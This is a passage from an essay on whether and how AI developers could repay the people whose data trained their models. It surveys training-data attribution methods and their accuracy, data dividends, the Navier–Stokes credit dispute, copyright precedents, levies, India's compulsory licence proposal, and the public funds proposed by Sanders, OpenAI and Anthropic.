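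In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou made the Shapley value practical for machine learning with a method they called *Data Shapley*. They sampled the possible orders of adding data instead of using all of them, and stopped adding data once the model barely improved. This worked for small models, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the repeated retraining in such methods as infeasible for even moderately sized ones.

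Jiachen Wang and colleagues avoided retraining in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024). Their method, in-run Data Shapley, calculates how much each text used in a training step improved the model's score on a chosen test, then adds up these amounts over the whole run. However, a run uses the texts in only one order, so an explanation that appears early may get more credit than an equivalent one that appears later, when the model has less left to learn.

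*Influence functions* estimate leave-one-out values from a finished model. They start from a text's *gradient*, the set of small pushes that training on the text would give to the weights. If a training text pushes the weights in much the same direction as would make a particular answer more likely, it gets a high score for that answer:

influence of text z on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the error on the answer and on the training text. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training error curves as the weights change, and it corrects for some weights being able to move a long way with little effect. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens.

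Text matching is simpler. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's models, searches trillions of tokens of training data for the same strings of words, and displays the matching documents within seconds. This is possible because the institute publishes its training data, which the largest developers don't. The institute warns that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. A model can produce a common phrase without having learned it from any particular page.

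### How accurate the estimates are

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions in cases where they knew which sentences mattered. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model got a question right, the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. They then checked how many of the ten sentences that influence functions scored highest were among those removed.

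For one grammatical pattern, as in "there are few cars", up to 86 percent did. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was 30 percent, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best result was 35 percent on one collection of text and 26 percent on Wikipedia.

Many of the wrong sentences were still related to the question. With one method, 66 percent of the top sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. These sentences may have helped the model. But if payments followed the scores, much of the money for knowing the capital of France would go to people who had written about Paris for some other reason. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation.

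Results on larger models also raise doubts. Laura Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, in that study, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on three tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simple alternatives that don't measure influence sometimes did as well or better.

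Checking these scores takes much more computing than producing them. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, researchers used 190 hours on a graphics chip to calculate influence scores and about 5,700 hours on a faster chip to train 275 models, nearly all of them for checking the scores. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) limited its main retraining checks to models with at most 160 million weights, mostly because of the computing required.

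*STRIDE* (2026) tested larger models, with up to 1.38 billion weights. Its researchers trained models on 256 different subsets of the data and tested whether each method's scores predicted the differences between these models. Their own method did best and took 9.9 hours on the largest model, where some rival methods were too slow to finish. One older method's scores had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the true effects, where 1 would be perfect. Even the largest model is tiny compared with commercial ones. A developer could publish influence scores for a frontier model, but nobody could afford to retrain the model hundreds of times to confirm them.

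The choice of attribution method can also change the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. In court, a developer and a publisher could each use a respectable method and present quite different estimates of the publisher's contribution.

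### Paying people by measured impact

California's governor had recently proposed a "data dividend", a payment to people whose data technology companies use, when Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated one in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*. They trained simple models on ten standard datasets, including loan applications, medical records and product reviews. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each contribution reduced a model's errors, and converted the estimates into money.

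The last step, converting scores into payments, was difficult because some contributions make a model worse and the researchers didn't want to charge anyone. One solution was to raise every score by the same amount, so that the most harmful contribution earned nothing and the rest earned something. Most people then received about the same amount. Another was to pay nothing for harmful contributions and pay for the others in proportion to their benefit, which made payments extremely unequal even though the measurements were the same.

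The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone receives the same, to 100, when one person receives everything. Under some rules the index reached about 80, twice the figure for American incomes. In one dataset, a small group earned 25 to 50 times the average, and a rule that rewarded contributions for large effects, good or bad, paid the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

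Payments for product reviews were unequal for another reason. A few people write a large share of the reviews, so even a fixed payment per review went mostly to a small group. But adding up each reviewer's good and bad effects before raising all the scores lowered the Gini index to 1.6 or less.

Unequal compensation can be fair. Someone who lost a car should receive more than someone who lost a bicycle. Vincent and colleagues saw inequality as a fault because they were interested in dividends as a way to reduce economic inequality. If the aim is to repay a debt, the more serious problem is that one contributor could receive the same as her neighbour or fifty times as much, depending on an accounting convention.

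They also warned about accuracy. Influence functions tracked the true effect of removing a contribution very well for the simplest models, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation for a neural network was only 0.24. Today's language models are very large neural networks, and the newer tests suggest that the problem remains.

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *FU-AUTHOR*, that developers could also manipulate the payments. They trained a small model on twenty popular books and supposed that fifteen required payment to their authors, while the other five were free to use. An independent auditor would examine the model's output and credit the training passages that most influenced it. At first, the fifteen authors received 72 cents of every dollar. After further training, they received 26 cents under one attribution method and 60 cents under another, although an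 AI judge found the model's writing more recognisably like the source books than before.

This can happen because a text that a model has learned very well no longer changes the weights much, so its score falls. A developer could therefore use an author's book more thoroughly and pay her less for it, without breaking any rule. With the largest cut, the model's accuracy in predicting the next word of the authors' books fell from 68 to 48 percent, a loss few companies would accept. In a milder version, the authors lost 7 to 9 percent of their income and accuracy fell to about 61 percent. Keating and colleagues conclude that any payment scheme needs testing against companies that follow the rules and also want to save money.

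### One writer's share

Paying by the word would avoid most of these difficulties. If a developer's training data contains 10 trillion words and one writer produced a million of them, about fourteen novels' worth, her share would be one ten-millionth.

OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at a rate of about $151 billion a year in late November 2026. If both had trained on this collection and paid a tenth of their revenue into a pool for its authors, the pool would hold $15.1 billion a year:

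$15.1 billion × (1 million / 10 trillion) = $1,510 a year

That is a useful sum, but few people have written a million words. A 70,000-word novel would earn $106 a year, so its author would need 28 years to collect the $3,000 that Anthropic's settlement pays for a pirated book. Someone who wrote 5,000 words of forum answers would get $7.55 a year. If the pool were only $1 billion, the person with a million words would get $100 a year and the forum user 50 cents. A pool funded from Anthropic's operating profit would have been empty in the first half of 2026, because the company made a loss.

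These payments are possible only if somebody can find the authors. Many forum answers list only a nickname and an email address that stopped working years ago. Checking one person's identity and paying her could easily cost more than $7.55.

*AME* (2026) points out that payment by volume is easy to carry out but ignores differences in the value of contributions. A short proof may be more valuable than a million words of celebrity gossip. Payment by the word would also reward padding, and as of 2026 anyone can use a chatbot to produce a million words in an afternoon.

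### Ideas leave fewer traces than text

A shopkeeper asks a chatbot why her accounts don't balance, and it finds a payment she entered only once. Its answer relies on double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants worked out in the Middle Ages and the friar Luca Pacioli described in a printed book in 1494. The model probably learned the method from modern textbooks, course notes and forum answers. OLMoTrace might match a sentence in the answer to an accountant's blog from 2015, and an influence function might rank a textbook highest, but neither would trace the method back to the merchants.

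Attribution methods estimate how a model would change if a text were removed from its training data. Removing Pacioli's book would change almost nothing, because thousands of later books repeat what is in it. But if nobody had ever thought of double-entry bookkeeping, those later books wouldn't contain it either. People who say that AI companies owe a debt to earlier thinkers are imagining a history without those thinkers. Retraining a model can't test what would have happened in that history, and better records wouldn't solve the problem.

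People who never publish also pass on ideas. A physics teacher may find a clear way to explain entropy, and ten years later one of her pupils may use it in a textbook. Only the pupil's words are in the training data, so the teacher will receive nothing under any method that starts from text.

A model can learn even a simple fact in several ways. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the full model got about 660 of the facts for which Wikipedia offered reasonable support right. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of such a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model still got about 400 of them right. Some of these may have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and the filter must have missed some sentences. But a model can also infer a good deal from related text, as a person might guess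 that someone called Giuseppe who was born in Naples speaks Italian.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

A quarrel among mathematicians in September 2026 shows how hard it is to trace ideas, even when everyone involved is alive and the events are a few weeks old. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work.

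Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying closely related problems in private. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they had worked together for about a year using several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex, and obtained their key results on 15 August. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from their work and rushed to pursue it. He also raised the possibility that their private Codex material had played a role, but said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

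Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wanted to keep Alpöge's name off a proposed paper because he worked for a competitor. *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reports Bubeck's reply that he couldn't regard Alpöge as an independent academic once he knew the pair had used Anthropic's models.

OpenAI denies using the pair's work. It acknowledges that it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with them, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before they published it. At first it also said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, the company said "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex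 prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, including through training. Those two months include the August results but not the whole year of collaboration.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI's approach appeared to be different from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's solution to the full problem follows a similar method. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Buckmaster and Alpöge didn't invent the method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it over several years, and Buckmaster gives them much of the credit for his own results.

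Even if OpenAI's denial is completely accurate, other people's ideas may have helped it in ways that training records wouldn't show. The rumour that prompted OpenAI to work on the Millennium Prize problems arrived by word of mouth. It may have helped less than it seems, since OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents every version of the Navier–Stokes problem, including the ones without an outside force. The agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet. If they read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers there, the papers influenced the proof without necessarily being training data, so the methods described above could miss them.

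Mathematicians usually deal with such debts by citing each other, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether an earlier paper contributed 10 or 60 percent of a proof. The economist Dean Baker emphasises this in *AI Didn't Steal the Mathematician's Work, Sam Altman Did* (2026), though he writes that he can't judge whether the allegation in his title is true. He compares the alleged conduct to attending a colleague's seminar, adding the last step to the argument and publishing it as one's own. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so it wouldn't prevent that, but the norms of science are supposed to.

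Those norms matter more here than money. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing and says it won't claim the $1 million prize. The mathematician Terence Tao worried that researchers now have an incentive to stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour can set off a huge AI effort before the original project is finished. If he is right, paying mathematicians by the word for their published papers would do little to persuade them to keep sharing such ideas.

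### When courts and music societies estimate

A debt is normally still owed even if the amount is hard to calculate. In 1932 the film studio MGM released *Letty Lynton*, which had copied parts of a play called *Dishonored Lady*. The film made about $588,000 in profit, but much of its success was due to Joan Crawford and the rest of the cast. Expert witnesses put the play's contribution at 5 to 12 percent. The courts awarded the playwrights 20 percent of the profit, deliberately leaning in their favour, and in 1940 the Supreme Court approved the award, requiring only a reasonable approximation.

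Under American copyright law, an owner who claims an infringer's profits has to prove only the revenue connected with the infringement, and the infringer has to show how much of it came from other factors. If that rule applied to an AI developer, the lack of a reliable attribution method would hurt the developer more than the author.

The owner does have to show some connection, however. The Seattle Symphony used a picture of Jack Mackie's public sculpture without permission in a collage for a concert brochure. In 2002 an appeals court refused him a share of the ticket revenue because nobody could say whether his work had persuaded anyone to subscribe. A writer with one book among millions is in much the same position. She might prove that a developer copied her book and recover a licence fee or a fixed sum, but she would struggle to show that any customer paid for the model because of it.

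Music societies have divided licence fees using imperfect measurements for about a century. ASCAP in the United States and PRS for Music in Britain sell a bar a single licence to play any song in their catalogues. Bars don't record every song they play, so the societies divide much of this money using samples and broadcast records. A songwriter whose work is popular in a few bars but never played on the radio will probably receive too little. Songwriters accept this because they would otherwise have to negotiate with every bar themselves.

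In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out when measurements of artists' contributions to AI music are good enough for royalties. They trained a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, retrained it 22 times with one artist missing each time, and compared the actual effect of each removal with the estimates from two attribution methods. The two methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand, which would considerably change royalty payments.

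In their model, an artist receives a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the method credits to her. Royalties tie her pay to her contribution, but when the measurements are noisy, they also make her income unpredictable for no good reason. The royalty rate that best balances the two is

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

Informativeness is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the measured one rises by one unit. It would be 1 for a perfect measurement and 0 for a useless one, and it was about 0.05 for the typical artist in the experiment. With a risk aversion of 2, her royalty would be about 2.5 percent of the revenue credited to her, and nearly all her pay would come from the fixed fee. At most one of the 22 artists had a contribution that either method could measure precisely enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. Zhang and colleagues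 estimate that closing half the gap between current methods and perfect measurement would require signals 25 to 40 times as strong relative to the noise.

Poor measurement therefore changes the form of a debt more than it reduces the total. The thousand authors who would get 6 cents each are still owed about $60 in total under the Shapley rule, even if sending the payments would cost more than that. But courts and music societies estimate amounts only after something such as a copyright or a contract has established that a payment is due. The playwrights owned *Dishonored Lady*, and the bar needs a licence. Pacioli's merchants and the physics teacher have no such right, and perfect attribution wouldn't give them one.

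## Paying groups or the whole public instead of individuals

A scheme that pays a group or a whole population doesn't have to measure what each person contributed to a model. It still needs rules for who pays, who receives the money and how to calculate the amount. These rules often don't fit the reason supporters give for the scheme, so checking them is a good way to test whether the scheme repays a debt.

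### A levy on tape recorders

When West Germans began copying records onto tape at home in the 1950s, the courts held that they needed permission from the owners of the music. But collecting a fee from every household was impractical. GEMA, the German music rights society, wanted shops to pass on tape-recorder buyers' identity-card details. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice refused, partly because checking what people taped would have meant intruding on their homes. The following year, parliament allowed taping for private use and charged recorder makers a levy, which societies such as GEMA shared out among rights holders.

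Many other countries followed. A 1992 law in the United States imposed a levy of 2 percent of the price on digital audio recorders and 3 percent on blank digital tapes and discs. French law reserves a quarter of its levy for live performances, training and new work, so some of the money goes to musicians as a group. In 2010 the European Union's highest court ruled that such a levy must reflect the harm that private copying does to authors, so Spain couldn't charge its levy on blank discs that offices bought for their own files.

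These levies show that a government can charge for copying without tracing each copy. They are imprecise, since someone who records her children singing pays as much as someone who records the Beatles. They were justified because they replaced a fee that authors already had a right to but couldn't collect. A levy on AI would have the same justification only where training needs a copyright owner's permission. GEMA had a list of songwriters but couldn't find the people who copied their songs. With AI, companies like OpenAI are easy to find, but nobody has a list of the people who wrote the web.

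### India's proposed compulsory licence

An Indian government committee proposed a much larger scheme of this kind in December 2025, in a working paper called *One Nation, One License, One Payment*. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* explains that developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owner couldn't refuse. In return, developers would pay a flat percentage of the AI system's global revenue. A second committee would set the percentage and review it every three years. Developers would owe nothing until the system began to earn money.

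A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties and pass them to one organisation for each kind of work, such as music or books. These organisations would pay creators who had registered their works, either pro rata or with more for works that had high traffic, awards or past licensing deals. Many regional and folk artists have no organisation, so their share would go into a welfare fund. If they formed an organisation within three years, it would receive the money. Otherwise the money would benefit their community as a whole. The welfare fund is one of the better ideas in the plan, because it pays a group without relying on a guess about what each member contributed.

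Critics object that India's plan would pay the wrong people. Scaria, an Indian law professor, expects only large copyright holders, such as music labels and big publishers, to gain much. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) welcomes the switch from asking permission to sharing revenue, but argues that the problem extends well beyond copyright. Under the plan, developers would pay nothing for knowledge that has no copyright owner, however useful it was to them.

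Basing the royalty on global revenue also causes difficulties. For a small developer with revenue of $100 million and costs of $99 million, a 2 percent royalty would cost $2 million and turn a profit into a loss, while a large company could pay the same percentage out of other income. SpicyIP (2026), an Indian blog on intellectual property, warns that the surviving small developers would probably be absorbed by the few biggest companies. And if India may charge 2 percent of global revenue, so may every other country, and twenty countries with the same rule would together take 40 percent. A charge on revenue from Indian customers alone would avoid this overlap.

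Scaria also argues that a compulsory licence makes sense only if training without one would infringe copyright. If it wouldn't, he thinks the payment is a tax on AI developers, and that the government should call it one and share the proceeds with everyone. The Delhi High Court has since given the first Indian decision on the question, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe the result as a narrow escape for OpenAI. The decision was on a request for an interim order, so it is unlikely to settle the question.

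The Indian scheme is still a proposal. Nasscom, the technology industry's trade association, sat on the committee but dissented because it wanted to allow training by default and let owners opt out. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that a second working paper the government had promised by February had still not appeared.

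Many copyright owners dislike compulsory licences too. India's content industry told the committee that it wanted voluntary deals. In November 2026 the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents rights-holders from film studios to illustrators, wrote to Australia's prime minister to oppose similar plans there, including extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society can license the works of people who never joined it. The coalition fears that creators would receive a tiny fraction of what their work is worth and that voluntary deals would stop. Its members also regard training without consent as theft, and a compulsory licence would not meet that objection because it requires payment but not consent.

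### Bargaining as a group

Contributors could also negotiate together. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li argue that journalists, researchers and artists should form coalitions to bargain with AI developers. A freelance journalist who withholds her articles alone has no bargaining power, because a developer can find thousands of similar articles. If most journalists withheld theirs, the developer would have little current news.

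The three worry mainly that people who produce information will stop if they can't earn a living from it, and that the commons will then collapse. Like other arguments from incentives, this is a reason to pay for next year's articles rather than for old forum answers. American competition law is also an obstacle. It generally lets employees bargain together but treats freelancers as separate businesses, so freelancers who agree on a price could be breaking the law.

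A public body could bargain on behalf of everyone. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), Alan Chan, Herbie Bradley and Nitarshan Rajkumar proposed a public data trust that would collect the open web and license it to developers for a percentage of their revenue. They hoped to offset the harm that AI might do to the commons and to workers. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023), Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth instead wanted developers to add good data to the commons and to share ownership with communities that supply data for the later stages of training.

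The trust would have had trouble finding customers because developers could already copy the same pages for free, and by 2023 they had copied many of them. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar therefore suggested incentives and possibly regulation to make developers train only on the trust's data. This would be enclosure in Boyle's sense, although the public would receive the payments.

### A tax that developers could avoid

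Vincent had found in earlier work on data dividends that payments varied wildly with the accounting rules. A week after Sanders's article appeared in June 2026, he proposed a "presumptive commons-rent tax", where *rent* means profit beyond what a company needs to make its investment worthwhile. Tax authorities would presume that a fixed share of the rent from a very capable AI system came from shared knowledge, and developers could reduce that share by proving that less of it did.

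In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents and the presumed share is 50 percent, so the developer would pay tax on $5 billion. If the developer could show that half of the useful data came from licensed or otherwise fair sources, it would pay tax on $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of 20 percent, chosen here for illustration, its bill would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Developers could also earn credits by supporting Wikipedia or giving away model weights.

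A developer would have to list its data sources, prove how it obtained them and record how much it used each one. It would also have to train models on different mixtures of data to show which sources mattered. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and tax authorities would set the rules. If the evidence left any doubt, the developer would pay more, as an infringer does when American courts calculate its profits under copyright law.

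Of the schemes discussed here, this one comes closest to charging developers for what they took without paying. But Vincent's 50 percent is a placeholder, and he writes that "we just need to pick some number". Attribution is also still so inaccurate that an honest developer might be unable to prove its case and would be taxed through no fault of its own. And since more capable models would face a higher presumed rate, a developer that improved its model by inventing a better algorithm could owe more for shared knowledge without using more of it. Vincent acknowledges that capability may eventually stop being a good guide to how much a model depends on data.

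The tax also wouldn't repay a debt to earlier generations. Suppose a developer licenses a physics textbook. The licence counts as fair acquisition, so the developer can use it to reduce its tax. The developer pays the publisher for the sentences but no longer pays a charge for the physics, which the publisher inherited like everyone else.

### Equal payments to Americans

Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a simpler scheme in *The AI Dividend* (2023). Companies with annual revenue above $10 million would pay a fee on everything their generative AI systems produced, charged by the word, pixel or other unit. The US Department of Commerce would divide the money equally among all American adults every quarter. The first payment would be a paper cheque, to make sure people noticed it.

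Raghavan and Schneier presented the fee purely as compensation for people's data, not as a remedy for harm. A system would be exempt only if it used nothing but private data, with the explicit permission of the data's creators. They chose equal payments because nobody can determine whose data matters most. Equal payment is reasonable when contributors' shares are unknown, but an American who has never posted anything would receive as much as a prolific Wikipedia editor, while a 16-year-old programmer and a Canadian would receive nothing.

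Companies would also owe the fee on answers they give away, which would make free chatbots more expensive to provide. Raghavan and Schneier thought most uses would remain affordable even at 100 times the cost of generating the text. That may have been true in 2023, when people mostly asked for one answer at a time. AI agents now work for hours and produce a lot of text that nobody reads, so such a fee would make much of their work too expensive.

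Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take shares instead of charging for output. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the one-time 50 percent tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, so Google, for example, couldn't keep Gemini and its search engine in one company. A company that failed to hand over the shares would face a $1 million penalty on top of the tax. That penalty would be very small compared with the tax on a company like Anthropic, which would owe about $600 billion based on the roughly $1.2 trillion at which investors valued it in late November.

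The bill covers AI data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models. A company that rents out chips would lose half its shares even though it has not copied anyone's forum answers, and so would a developer that had licensed all its training data. The tax base therefore fits Sanders's wish to control the AI industry much better than his claim that the industry owes people for their knowledge.

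Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the taxed companies are worth $14 trillion. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, puts the value of the shares at only a little over $1 trillion. He counts Anthropic, OpenAI and a separate company for Gemini, while the larger figure must include many others, probably chip and data-centre companies. The dividend depends heavily on which companies are counted, because 5 percent of $1 trillion would be only about $146 per American per year.

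The fund's income is also uncertain. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so it had no profits to distribute. If the fund had to sell 5 percent of its shares every year to pay the dividend, its 50 percent stake would shrink to about 24 percent after 14 years, reducing the voting power that Sanders wants. His office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and the dividend would fall too, even though taxpayers would not have paid for the shares.

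### $1,000 for each American or $43 for everyone

A 5 percent dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion a year. That could be divided in two ways:

$350 billion ÷ 342 million Americans = about $1,020 each

$350 billion ÷ 8.2 billion people = about $43 each

Sanders bases his claim on "the collective knowledge of humanity", which supports the second calculation. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, but they would receive all the money. If the debt is to everyone, $43 is the right payment, even though it looks disappointing. It would be worth far more in some places than in others, and in Malawi it would be close to a month's average income.

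Raghavan and Schneier anticipated this objection to their dividend, arguing that American data is the most valuable for models that people use in America, and that other countries could set up similar schemes. This is partly right. A chatbot that advises Americans on their tax returns relies mostly on American documents. But one that helps them write software relies on Python, which a Dutch programmer created, and on answers from programmers all over the world. Much of the English text it learned from came from Britain, India and Nigeria.

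Other countries could copy a fee on sales more easily than a tax on shares, since every country has customers to tax. Kenya has no company like Anthropic whose shares it could take, although Kenyans are as much heirs to accumulated knowledge as Californians are. Under Sanders's method, the money would go to whichever country the companies are based in.

Congress can tax American companies and has a duty to American citizens. These facts explain who can collect the money, but they don't establish who is owed it. If a man owes money to 25 people and one of them gets hold of his wallet, that person may not keep the others' shares.

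A national fund is easier to defend on grounds other than repaying a debt. Americans who lose their jobs to AI will rely on American unemployment benefits, and American voters have a legitimate interest in controlling companies based in their country. Sanders gives both reasons too. Neither reason depends on where the training data came from or implies that Americans should have all the proceeds of humanity's knowledge.

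Vincent considers a single global fund morally attractive because the data crosses borders. He thinks it is more realistic for national or regional funds to collect the money and, by treaty, give some of it to global public goods and the institutions that maintain the commons. Supporting Wikipedia or open scientific archives would also spare governments from sending small payments to 8.2 billion people, many of whom have no bank account.

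### Shares that companies have offered

OpenAI has also proposed giving the public a stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its shares to start a Public Wealth Fund, which would share returns from AI with citizens. It had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reported in July 2026, citing the Financial Times, that Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to give 5 percent.

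At OpenAI's late-November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the donation would be worth between $12.5 billion and $62.5 billion. The reports describe only a proposal, and its stated aim is to share future gains rather than to pay contributors for past work. A flat 5 percent would also be an odd way to repay a debt, since a developer that licensed all its data would give the same share as one that licensed none. Sanders and Schneier are more cynical about the motive. They think AI billionaires expect to get back more than they give, because a government that owns shares will adopt policies that protect the shares' value.

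Anthropic announced its own plan on 18 October. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If that baseline were $1.2 trillion, the first 5 percent would be worth $60 billion. If the company's value then rose 50 percent, to $1.8 trillion, and the board added the 2 percent, the fund's 7 percent would be worth $126 billion.

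Anthropic describes the fund as a new way to pursue its mission, not as payment of a debt. It gives donations to non-profits and payments to particular groups of people as examples, and suggests that the fund could help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The internal memo of 2021, by contrast, proposed paying data producers in proportion to their contributions. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that the pledge came as the company prepared for a record-breaking stock-market listing and the public was turning against AI.

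The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public has no claim to the money until Anthropic gives it away. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that a week after the announcement, the fund's recipients and governance were undecided and stockholders had yet to approve it. If the fund were repaying a debt, the people owed would usually expect to know at least that they were owed something. The fund could still do a great deal of good, and it is a much larger gift than most companies ever make.

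The table compares these offers with the main proposals for compulsory payment.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | What the amount depends on | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's licence (2025) | Developers with revenue | Copyright owners and a welfare fund | Global revenue | Fair pay for creators, legal certainty for developers |
| Commons-rent tax (2026) | Developers with highly capable models | National funds, ideally a global one | Rents and unexplained data | Private gain from shared knowledge |
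| AI Dividend (2023) | Large US companies and all foreign ones | American adults | Amount of AI output | Americans' contribution of data |
| Sanders's bill (2026) | Large AI companies | The American public | Company shares | Humanity's knowledge, public control |
| OpenAI's offer (2026) | OpenAI, perhaps its rivals | American citizens | Company shares | Sharing the returns from AI |
| Anthropic's fund (2026) | Anthropic | Undecided | Company shares | Its mission, including help for workers |

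### Paying with access

A company can also repay the public by letting others use its knowledge. American courts and regulators have required this before, most famously in the 1956 AT&T agreement, which Armstrong uses to open his argument about AI.

The government had accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. To settle the case, AT&T agreed to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents without charge. These included patents on the transistor, and many had nothing to do with telephones. AT&T could charge reasonable fees for later patents, and it kept its telephone monopoly.

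The economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer studied the effects in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They counted how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's old ones, and compared this with citations of similar patents that the agreement did not cover. In a 2017 version, they found that citations rose about 17 percent relative to the comparison group in the first five years. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. But citations did not rise in telephone equipment, the market the case was about. AT&T still bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so rivals that could use the patents for free had hardly anyone to sell to.

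This is good evidence that opening up knowledge can benefit the public without a dividend. Open access also reaches across national borders more easily than cash does, because people in any country can download a published model. But AT&T opened its patents to settle a monopoly case, not to repay the earlier scientists whose physics made the transistor possible.

A similar agreement for AI would have to go further. Patents are public documents, so AT&T's competitors could already read how its inventions worked and needed only permission to use them. AI developers keep their best methods and weights secret, so a court or regulator would have to make them publish the weights or sell access to competitors on fair terms. Weights can't be withdrawn once they are published, which is a serious drawback if a model turns out to be useful for cyberattacks. And if a few companies still controlled most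 of the chips, new AI firms might be in the same position as the makers of telephone equipment.

Sanders and Schneier prefer an "AI public option", in which public institutions build and run models that compete with private ones. They acknowledge that Apertus, their Swiss example, can't match the performance of the best commercial models. A public option would give people access to AI without taking anything from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the case for it doesn't depend on whether those companies owe a debt. However, taxpayers would have to pay for it.

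### Conflicts of interest

Sanders and Schneier's main objection to Senator Sanders's bill is that a government that owned half of an AI company would profit from its growth, and so might relax safety rules, allow the company to exploit workers or protect it from competitors. They cite Norway, whose government they think has held back on climate policy because it depends on oil companies. Leddy quotes a similar point from Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who says of AI companies that the government already "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them".

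The economist Dean Baker has the opposite worry. In a passage that the People's Policy Project quotes, he argues that President Trump already uses the government's power to enrich himself and silence critics, so progressives should not give him more power over companies. Bruenig replies that Trump has pressured the television network CBS and had Anthropic withdraw a leading model without owning shares in either. He adds that Trump's government has acquired stakes worth around $27 billion in 29 companies, and that its most significant use of them so far was to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois.

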